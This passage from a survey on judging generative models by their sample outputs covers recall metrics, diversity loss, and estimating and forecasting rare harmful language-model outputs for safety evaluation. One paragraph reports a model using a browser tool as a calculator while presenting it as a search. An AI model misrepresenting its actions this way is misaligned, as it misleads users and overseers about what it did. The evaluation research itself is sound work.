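Alaa and colleagues proposed a replacement, β-recall. It keeps only the most typical fraction β of the outputs and measures what share of the real items they cover, for every β from 0 to 1. At β = 0.9, nearly all the outputs kept from the damaged set would be zeros, so they would cover only about a tenth of the real digits. In the experiment, the score based on β-recall fell as the damage increased.

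Newer tests have found similar weaknesses. *CADMA* (2026) gradually moved samples from six clusters into a seventh, and several recall scores stayed high even after most of the samples had moved. *Position* (2025), which argues that all current measures of quality and variety are flawed, distinguishes between thinning out nine of ten clusters at the same time and removing them one by one. Standard recall should detect the removal of whole clusters, because each missing cluster leaves a hole in the support, but it can easily miss the thinning.

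### The birthday-paradox test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, introduced a way to estimate how many distinct outputs a model has without comparing them with the training data. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. If a model has N equally likely outputs, the chance of at least one repeat among s of them is about

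1 − e^(−s²/2N)

If a model can produce N equally likely images, repeats become likely in a batch of about √N images, so repeats in a small batch mean that N is small. To test for this, researchers generate a batch, use a program to find the 20 most similar pairs, and check those pairs for duplicates by eye. They do this with several new batches to see how often duplicates occur.

For two GANs trained on celebrity faces, batches of about 400 images contained duplicates at least half the time. Arora and Zhang concluded that each model could generate fewer than 400², or 160,000, distinct faces, which is fewer than the roughly 200,000 training photographs. (The formula above gives about 115,000.) For a third GAN, ALI, duplicates were this common only in batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million distinct faces. The duplicates were not copies of training images, so they reflect a lack of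 variety rather than memorisation.

The results also varied between classes within a single model. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 with class labels needed batches of 500 to repeat an aeroplane but only 50 to repeat a car. That implies it can generate at most about 2,500 distinct cars, while CIFAR-10 has 6,000. Even so, a page of 20 generated cars would contain a repeat only about one time in ten.

A model can repeat an image even if it has many distinct outputs. If it produces one image 10% of the time and never repeats any other, 20 outputs have a 61% chance of containing that image at least twice. Arora and Zhang reply that producing one image so often would also be a fault. The test worked poorly on VAEs, because their faces were too blurry for a person to tell whether two were the same. The test also can't identify what is missing, since a model could produce a million distinct faces and none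 with glasses.

### Missing concepts in diffusion models

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for missing content in four diffusion models without choosing the objects in advance. They took 10,000 captioned photographs and had Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky generate an image from each caption. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each image using a few of many learned features, gave them 32,000 "concepts" to compare. For each concept k they computed

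δ(k) = σ(average strength in generated images − average strength in real images)

where σ squeezes the difference into the range from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 means no difference. They called a concept suppressed if its value was below 0.1 and exaggerated if it was above 0.9.

The models suppressed concepts such as bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, and exaggerated others such as palm trees and wood backgrounds. All four tended to suppress more than they exaggerated. They usually did worst on concepts that were rare in the real photographs. Some gaps appeared in only one model. Kandinsky, for example, left out a pan that the other three drew. The values for the two versions of Stable Diffusion correlated at 0.82, but those for Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's.

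The comparison depends on the captions. If a photograph contains a bird feeder that its caption doesn't mention, little would lead the model to draw one. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that vague captions explain some of the differences. The white space is stronger evidence, because the caption in their example specified it and all four models failed to draw it. Their method also can't find concepts that the autoencoder doesn't represent, and 10,000 photographs may not contain enough examples of the rarest ones. The models are also fairly old, so current ones may not have the same gaps.

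*MineTheGap* (2025) compares a set of generated images with a list of more specific versions of the prompt and reports which versions never appeared. For "A photo of a doctor", the images from FLUX.1 Schnell included no female doctor, while those from three other models included at least one. This doesn't show that FLUX.1 Schnell can't draw a female doctor. It presumably would if the prompt specified one, and it may occasionally do so for the original prompt, which a small set of images could easily miss.

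### How many outputs it takes

If a behaviour occurs independently in each output with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n outputs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Outputs examined | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

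A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly not appear on a page of 20 outputs. You would need about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but in a million uses it should occur about 100 times. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots have so many users that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent after release.

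The calculation also shows that a page of examples without a fault is weak evidence that the fault is rare. If none of 20 random outputs has the fault, its probability could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Seeing a fault once doesn't establish its rate either. One occurrence in 30,000 outputs is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 5,400 to 1 in 1.2 million.

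A set of language model outputs can miss rare behaviour if it covers too few prompts or too few outputs per prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next token, 1.6% of the requests received a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74.0% received at least one. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 1.6% and 63.9%, so the two models looked equally safe from single answers but differed over 10,000 samples.

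An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and rare mistakes add up over 10,000 answers for each request. If the judge wrongly flagged an average of one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would have at least one answer flagged by mistake. But only 17.9% of requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B, had any answer flagged as harmful. Unless the judge was much less reliable on Llama's answers, its mistakes can explain only a small part of the 74%.

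### Forecasting behaviour that has not appeared

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate how a model will behave over many more prompts than anyone has tested. The method starts from a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one output for that prompt shows a given behaviour. This probability can be 1 in 10,000 even if every answer anyone has seen was harmless. Researchers with access to the model's token probabilities can sometimes calculate it exactly for a specific text. Otherwise, they have to estimate it by sampling repeatedly.

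Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will tend to contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues forecast how the worst value grows using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

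For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. These probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrank by a third when the group of prompts became ten times more selective. The straight line implies that it will keep shrinking by a third:

| Share of prompts above the value | Elicitation probability | Source |
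|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A set of 100,000 prompts should therefore include one that produces the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, even though the test probably never produced it. Many prompts that each rarely produce the behaviour can also add up to a large risk. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

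Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. They made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

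A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the average error was larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% refers to the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a given probability were more accurate, with average errors of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with more than 3 for the simpler method.

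The forecasts also depend on only the ten highest-scoring prompts, so a different test set could give a different line. They can't predict a behaviour that depends on one unusual phrase and is no more likely with similar prompts, because it wouldn't affect those ten scores. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a specific text or keyword, although a model can give the same information in other words. The forecasts were still accurate in a smaller experiment that counted useful answers of any wording.

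Later work has addressed some of these problems. Angell and colleagues estimate elicitation probabilities with importance sampling. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. They could estimate probabilities of this size from 500 samples, and in general needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) says that more precise estimates of this kind could be used in the forecasts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method outside language models and trains agents so that a small test better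 predicts their worst results.

### Whether test prompts resemble real use

Jones and colleagues' forecasts assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution. This assumption matters because Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. People who want a harmful answer may also change their prompts until one works.

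One way to get realistic prompts is to reuse real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations that users had with an earlier OpenAI model and had a new model replace the last reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour occurred and compared these rates with those after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5 for several GPT-5 models.

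For GPT-5.4, the largest error was a factor of 21, for how often the model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. Changes in what users asked contributed much less, and without the simulation problems the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that last month's prompts are a good stand-in for next month's when ordinary people use similar chatbots, but it gives much less support to forecasts about people trying to get around a model's safeguards.

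Realistic prompts also don't remove the need for large samples. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

### How far criticisms, stratified sampling and targeted search help

Choosing examples more carefully, instead of showing only typical or random outputs, can fill some of these gaps. Criticisms, which are the items that a set of prototypes represents worst, help when the pool contains something unusual. But selection is limited to the pool, and a pool of 2,000 outputs has only an 18% chance of containing a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Criticisms are more useful for finding missing content if they come from the training data. One can choose prototypes from the model's outputs and then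 look for training images that they represent badly, much as Lloyd and Ghahramani compared real and generated digits.

Stratified sampling divides the possible prompts or outputs into groups and takes a set number from each. Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of its prompts in Welsh and fails on 1% of those, but never fails in other languages. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 30,000 random prompts but only about 300 Welsh ones. This works only if someone thinks to separate the Welsh prompts. If the failures are spread evenly over all languages, grouping by language doesn't make them easier to find.

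Asking for each group by name can also make a model look more complete than it is. *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models* (2025) trained diffusion models on artificial data with 9 to 900 clusters. Without labels, the models fitted the data worse as the number of clusters grew, but models given cluster labels fitted it well even with 900. A page with one example per label would therefore show what a model can generate when given a label, which may differ from what it generates without one.

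Targeted search looks for prompts that cause a particular failure and is the most effective of the three at finding rare examples, but it shows only that the failure is possible. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find cases too rare to occur in practice, and may miss common ones if it covers the wrong prompts.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare behaviour and estimate its probability. Their method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme results, and generates variations whose results are at least as extreme. It repeats this until it reaches the behaviour of interest. If one prompt in ten passes at each of four stages, the overall probability is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, but each stage needs only enough prompts to measure a probability of about one in ten. They used as few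 as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote excessively long answers.

However, a computer assembles these prompts from random numbers, so they may not resemble anything a user would type. The estimated probabilities changed substantially with the method of generating prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say the estimates are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, not for predicting how often users will see the behaviour.

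## How sampling settings and later training change what looks typical

A generative model's typical output depends on the prompt, the sampling settings and the stage of training. *SimpleStrat*, which presents a method for getting more varied answers from language models, begins with the example of a chatbot that said "rock" 99 times out of 100 when asked to play rock-paper-scissors. Those answers show how the model behaves with that prompt. It could presumably name paper and scissors if asked to list the options, so the answers aren't evidence that it has learned little about them.

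### Temperature

The temperature, t, changes a language model's next-token probabilities before the sampler draws a token:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/t)

The sampler then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower temperatures favour the likely tokens, and near zero the sampler always takes the most likely one.

Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5, without changing the model, raises the coin's chance of heads from 90% to 98.8%, so 100 tosses contain about 1.2 tails on average instead of 10. The run of 100 heads was already the mode, but now it is also common, making up 29% of runs instead of one in 38,000.

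However, low temperature does not always lead to the mode. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that applying temperature token by token can change which whole texts are most likely. Suppose a story starts with "A" 60% of the time and continues in one of ten equally likely ways, or starts with "B" 40% of the time and always continues in the same way. The B story is the mode, at 40%, while each A story has 6%. At a temperature of 0.1, the B story falls to 1.7% and each A story rises to 9.8%, because the lower temperature favors "A" as the first token regardless of how many ways the story can continue.

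A high sampling temperature makes outputs more varied but also adds errors. Slocum and colleagues trained a chatbot on human preferences and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. It often named the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4 the names varied more, but many stories contained non-words, and one turned into fragments of computer code.

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, ten good tokens equally share 99% of the probability and 10,000 bad ones equally share the remaining 1%. Raising the temperature to 1.4 increases the bad tokens' share to 21%, or about one sampled token in five. Garbled stories sampled at this setting would therefore be poor evidence that the model can't write.

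### Truncation and guidance in image models

GANs have a similar control, called truncation. Usually, the sampler redraws any number in the latent vector that is too far from zero. An ordinary latent vector of 100 numbers lies about 10 from the origin. If every number must be between -0.2 and 0.2, the vector lies only about 1.2 from the origin, in a region that would otherwise almost never be sampled. Truncation tends to make individual images look better, but it makes the set less varied.

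In *Understanding Deep Generative Models with Generalized Empirical Likelihoods*, Ravuri, Rey and colleagues (2023) measured which real photographs a model is likely to leave out. They gave weights to ImageNet photographs and to generated images, then adjusted the weights as little as possible until the two sets matched on chosen features. The model is unlikely to represent a photograph whose weight falls to zero. With the GAN BigGAN-deep, lowering the truncation setting from 1.0 to 0.2 raised the number of photographs with zero weight from 14 to 3,420.

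Diffusion models use guidance to make images fit a caption or label more closely. In the common "classifier-free" form, the model predicts the noise twice, with and without the caption, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

noise used = (1 + β) × prediction with caption − β × prediction without caption

*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) explains that this roughly amounts to sampling from a sharpened distribution, in which the probability of the caption given the image is raised to a power. The paper gives the power as β, but 1 + β fits the formula better, because β = 0 should leave the model's ordinary captioned distribution unchanged.

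Suppose close-up portraits of dogs and pictures of distant dogs in a field are equally common, but the portraits are three times as likely to be captioned "a dog". Without guidance, the model draws three portraits for every distant dog. With a power of 3.5 the ratio would be 47 to 1, and with 7.5 it would be about 3,800 to 1. Real samplers only approximate this distribution, so these ratios are illustrative, but published results agree with their direction. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found that raising the guidance weight from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered both recall and the Vendi score, which *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes as the effective number of distinct kinds of image in a set.

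Some guidance can make the outputs more representative of the data. Ravuri and colleagues tested an older form of guidance, in which a separate classifier steers the diffusion model. The outputs matched real photographs best at a guidance scale of 1.0, not at zero. At higher scales, the number of photographs with zero weight rose to as many as 650. Comparing a model's guided images with its unguided ones shows how guidance affects that particular model. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) does this by measuring the change in the logarithm of the Vendi score.

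The prompt also affects variety. In *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026), an image model's Vendi score ranged from 2.05 to 1.51 across levels of prompt complexity, with complex prompts leaving less room for variation. A set of similar images may therefore reflect a detailed prompt, strong guidance or a narrow model, and the images alone don't show which.

### Preference training and the pull of familiar text

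A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers usually turn it into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on example answers and then training it on human preferences. Raters choose the better of two answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. A KL penalty of strength β limits how far this training moves the model from its starting point, called the reference model.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this training reduces variety because raters favour familiar text. They call this tendency typicality bias and model the reward for an answer as

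reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model)

If α is above zero, a more predictable answer gets a higher reward than an equally good but less predictable one. With the base model as the reference, the best model under this reward and the KL penalty is

trained probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × e^(true quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, the quality term cancels out and training simply raises their base probabilities to the power γ. This has the same effect as a low temperature applied to whole answers. The table shows three equally good jokes:

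| | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.996 |
| Joke B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Joke C | 0.20 | 0.11 | below 0.001 |

For γ = 2, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the new probabilities. According to Slocum and colleagues, β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so even a small bias of α = 0.1 gives a γ between 2 and 11. At γ = 11, a person who sampled the chatbot 100 times would probably see only joke A.

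To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair were to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimated α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

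This is good evidence that the preference exists, but not that all of it is a bias. A clear answer may be both more predictable and more helpful than a muddled one that is equally correct. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the Tulu-3 models, which come from a 70-billion-parameter Llama base model, after successive stages of training. They had the models continue poems and measured diversity as 100% minus the average similarity between the continuations. The base model scored 45.4%. With an ordinary prompt, the score was 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers and 10.8% after preference training.

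Preference training therefore roughly halved the remaining variety, as the theory would suggest. But the larger drop, of almost 25 percentage points, came before any preference data were used, so typicality bias in those data can't explain it. Other models lose most of their variety at a different stage, according to work reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026).

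Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, found a similar loss of diversity when they compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, with and without preference training, on questions such as which colour goes with a word. They asked each simulated person twice to separate one person's inconsistency from differences between people. The models with preference training were generally less diverse than their counterparts, and no model came close to human diversity, even at high temperatures or with prompts that described different people.

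### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no further training. The user asks for five jokes, each with a probability, instead of one. The idea is that the most typical response to such a request is a varied list.

In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. On the Tulu model after preference training, it kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for the ordinary prompt. People also noticed the difference when they rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

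| | One at a time | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Nearly all of the gain for jokes came from asking for a list, while most of the gain for poems and stories came from adding the probabilities.

Stated probabilities seem to add little for simple factual questions. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured what share of the valid answers a model found when asked for many at once. With 20 answers, Llama 8B covered 66.7% with or without stated probabilities. GPT-4o covered 67.2% without them and 62.3% with them.

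It is harder to tell whether the recovered variety has the right proportions. When Zhang and colleagues asked for US states, direct requests kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. The probabilities in Claude 4 Sonnet's answers, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. The result is encouraging, but states are an easy case because their names can be counted in text, and no such count exists for all possible coffee jokes.

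Even an accurate list wouldn't show what users normally get. If 95 of 100 ordinary requests return the same joke, a page of five different jokes shows what the model can write but makes its usual output look more varied than it is.

### Is the KL penalty to blame?

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety, and their account doesn't require raters to favour familiar text. If a share p of raters prefers one answer to another, they show that the best model under ordinary preference training has

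trained probability ∝ reference probability × p^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and 80% of raters prefer the first. With β = 0.1, training weights the answers in the ratio 0.8¹⁰ to 0.2¹⁰, so the trained model gives the first about 99.9999% of the time. A 52 to 48 split among raters becomes 69 to 31 in the model's answers, or about 3,000 to 1 with β = 0.01.

The penalty has this effect because a single setting, β, controls both how strongly it rewards variety and how strongly it keeps the model's answers probable under the reference model. A small β weakens both. Slocum and colleagues give each part its own strength, so that developers can reward variety more without tying the model more closely to the reference. In their tests, this produced more varied stories than ordinary preference training and did much less damage than a high temperature, though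 very strong settings still lowered quality.

The two accounts are largely compatible. In both, a small β amplifies whatever raters prefer. Typicality bias would explain why so many of those preferences are for familiar text, but even unbiased raters would rarely split exactly evenly. The accounts suggest different remedies, since removing the bias from the ratings would still leave slight preferences for a small β to amplify.

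### Models that are too varied

Skobelev and colleagues argue that low variety is not inevitable. They measure variety with the collision ratio, R, the chance that two of the model's answers to a prompt match, divided by the same chance for people. If people split 60 to 40 on a question, two of their answers match 52% of the time. If a model splits 90 to 10, two of its answers match 82% of the time, so R is 1.6. A ratio below 1 means the model's answers vary more than people's.

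Researchers tested four small chatbots on three large opinion surveys, asking each to answer as a member of a given demographic group. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, while the fourth started close to 1. For computer programs, the researchers measured structural similarity instead of exact matches. The medians there ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and two of the four models were more varied than human programmers.

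Some of the extra variety in the models' programs may consist of mistakes. The human programs had all passed the task's tests, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python, and wrong programs can differ in more ways than right ones.

Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios toward 1, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model's median was within 10% of the human level on every survey. Fine-tuning on small amounts of data could move a ratio away from 1. For the model that started closest to 1, the ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before falling back toward 1.

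These experiments used examples of people's answers, not judgements of which answer is better. They show that fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model repetitive, but they don't contradict either account of preference training, where the training target itself is less varied than people's answers.

### The case of Elara

Zhang and colleagues asked a chatbot for stories that start with "Without a goodbye," and printed three of them. In all three, a woman called Elara has vanished, her side of the bed is cold, and a man wonders why. With verbalized sampling, the three printed stories were about a friend's email, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing at work.

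Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, looked for the origin of such habits. They gave four current models short prompts such as "Write a story" and collected 20,000 stories. "Elara" appeared in 13.1% of them, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 common words, including "Elara", "Elias", "Mara" and "lighthouse". They then counted these words in 2,700 recent novels and in the published training data of OLMo 3. The table gives occurrences per million words. "Later training" refers to the stories used after the base model was finished.

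| Name | Novels | Web fiction | Fiction in later training | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 5,200 |

The generated stories show a strong tendency of the trained models under very short prompts. They are not evidence that the models had read a great many stories about Elara, because the name is about 1,000 times as common in the generated stories as in web fiction, and ten times as common as in the later training data. The later training data also don't predict which name will be most common, since Elara is the most common of the three names there but the least common in the generated stories.

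Sharpening can make a name that is slightly more likely than the others far more common in the output. If Elara had a 5% chance and 95 other names had 1% each, raising each probability to the power of 3 and rescaling would give Elara 57%. But this requires Elara to start ahead, and on the web it is rarer than Elias or Mara. Typicality bias alone therefore doesn't explain why Elara became so common. The name may already have been the most likely choice when a chatbot is asked for a story, which overall word counts would not show, or the fine-tuning on example answers may have put it ahead.

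Hamilton and Mimno found that 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's later training data contained at least one of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the example answers, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the last stage, reinforcement learning. They suggest that training may steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which were common in the other stories, and leave bland stories as the safe choice. They did not test this or retrain the model without the 3,053 stories, so those stories are a plausible but unproven source of the habit. The other three models' training data are not public.

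*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) measured how often names recurred in 44,782 stories that 20 models wrote in four languages between May and July 2026. Elara accounted for 18.0% of the named characters in the ordinary English stories. In the American birth records used for comparison, the most popular name, Jacob, accounted for 0.7%. A model's most common name made up 21% of its characters on average, and two characters picked at random from one model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time.

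Some models used another name more often than Elara. The most common name was Tiber for Gemma 3 in English, and Elias for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in all four languages. The form of the prompt also affected the names. Each story had to include five things, given as either words or pictures. Qwen 3.5 9B named 48 characters Elara in about 200 stories when it received words, but used the name only four times when it received pictures.

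Telling the models to avoid clichéd names did not help. Banning each model's 20 most common names reduced repetition, but other names became common instead, such as Hemlock in Gemma's stories. The share of English characters with names found in the birth records also fell from 52% to 20%. Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters, named 78 of them Zorvath under the ban. A user who saw only those stories would get a different impression of the names the model typically uses, and that impression would be an equally wrong guide to the text it was trained on.

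Mozo Quesada and colleagues had more success with a version of verbalized sampling. The model wrote each story with placeholders for the names, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities, and a program drew one set. This cut the chance of a shared name by 89%. Placeholders without the probabilities cut it by roughly 60%, so much of the reduction came from separating the naming from the writing. Even then, Qwen 3.5 9B still named between 9% and 12% of its characters Elara. Keeping a running count of names and penalising repeats brought the average reduction to 95%, but the stories' plots did not necessarily become more varied.

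## What people conclude from examples

Even accurate examples can leave a person with a false idea of a model, because the person has to guess from them how the model behaves in other cases. Researchers who test explanations on people may measure whether people like the explanation, feel that they understand the model, or can predict what it will do. Only the last of these tests whether a person's idea of the model matches its actual behaviour.

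### Prototypes, criticisms and a drawing game

Kim and colleagues call a method interpretable if a person can predict its results correctly and quickly, so they used prediction to test MMD-critic. In their pilot study, each question showed six groups of similar animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new picture that belonged to one of the groups. Each group appeared either as its full set of images or as a small selection of them. Four people each answered 21 questions, of which the first three were practice.

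| Images shown for each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random images | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

Guessing would be right 17% of the time. People did better with prototypes than with the same number of random images, and adding criticisms seemed to help further but took longer. However, the study had only 72 scored answers, about 18 per condition, so the gap between 87.5% and 75% is roughly two answers. Jitkrittum questions the paper's small number of participants, and Kim and colleagues planned a larger study.

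The task also tested what participants had learned about data, not about a model. Participants sorted real photographs into existing categories, so a good score shows that they had learned what a kit fox looks like.

*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a classifier tries to guess what the user is drawing. When the classifier failed, some users saw typical training drawings of the thing they had meant to draw. Others saw training drawings that resembled their own but were of different things.

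Users who saw the typical drawings felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. The comparisons with other things did not always have this effect, possibly because they sometimes exposed the classifier's limitations. Using such ratings to judge examples can therefore mislead, because an example that exposes a real limitation gives a truer picture of the classifier but may lead users to rate the classifier, and their own understanding of it, lower.

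### One output or several

People who use a language model usually see one output at a time. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied how people who are not AI experts design prompts and found that they often generalised from a single output. Some stopped working on a prompt as soon as it produced the behaviour they wanted, while others gave up on a promising prompt after one failure.

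Comparing two prompts by a few outputs is unreliable. Suppose one prompt works 80% of the time and another works 60% of the time. If a person tries each once, the better prompt scores higher in 32% of cases, the worse one scores higher in 12%, and they tie in 56%. With ten outputs from each, the better prompt scores higher 78% of the time, but the worse one still scores higher 11% of the time.

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tested whether seeing several outputs changes what people think of a model. They gave each of 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, one of four questions, such as who invented the lightbulb. Each participant saw one GPT-4 answer, ten answers, and another ten with similar sentences highlighted in the same colour. After each display, they filled in questionnaires about their workload, trust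 in the model and how human it seemed.

The display had no statistically significant effect on any of the questionnaires, though with 19 participants the study could easily have missed a real one. Reif and colleagues, whose study is described below, cite this work as showing that a single response encourages undue trust, but that was the hypothesis, and only the interviews support it.

The interviews suggest that people interpret the same kind of variation in a model's answers in opposite ways. After seeing different answers to a logic puzzle, one participant concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another thought that varied answers to the lightbulb question showed how much the model knew, and a third said that variation made the model seem more human.

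People also took agreement between answers as a sign that the answers were correct. One participant said that after getting the same main answer repeatedly, "I wouldn't even check Google". The logic puzzle, which asks which of three women has an elder brother, shows why this is risky. The answer is Clarissa, who has a brother and is the youngest in her family. But eight of the ten printed responses begin by naming Keira, who is the oldest in her family and so cannot have an elder brother. The responses accurately show that GPT-4 usually began with the wrong name, but a reader who took their agreement as a sign of truth would get the puzzle wrong.

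One participant who saw the conflicting answers said they had no idea what the system would do next time. On a questionnaire this might count as poor understanding, but it is more accurate than expecting the system to repeat its first answer every time.

### A graph or a list of outputs

*Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how people read a set of outputs from a generative model. It began with interviews of 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks. They often sampled five to ten outputs to get a feel for a prompt, and they found long lists of text overwhelming. Before she could run prompts automatically, one researcher recruited her husband and a graduate student to run them by hand hundreds of times, looking for rare behaviour.

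The interviewees had no shared definition of variety. One had noticed that a model's stories about a boy and his pet had different plots, but the boy was always Joe and the dog was always Fido, and she wasn't sure whether to call the stories similar. Choosing a similarity measure for a consensus output involves the same difficulty, except that here each person chooses informally while reading.

Reif and colleagues then built GROVE, a tool that merges many outputs into one graph. Each output is a path from left to right through its words. Paths meet where outputs share a word or use words with similar meanings. Words that occur in more outputs appear larger. This lets a reader quickly spot patterns, such as many characters being named Elara.

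Three online experiments compared the graph with a plain list of the same outputs. Participants acted as game designers whose prompts produced descriptions of monsters and places, and each participant used both displays.

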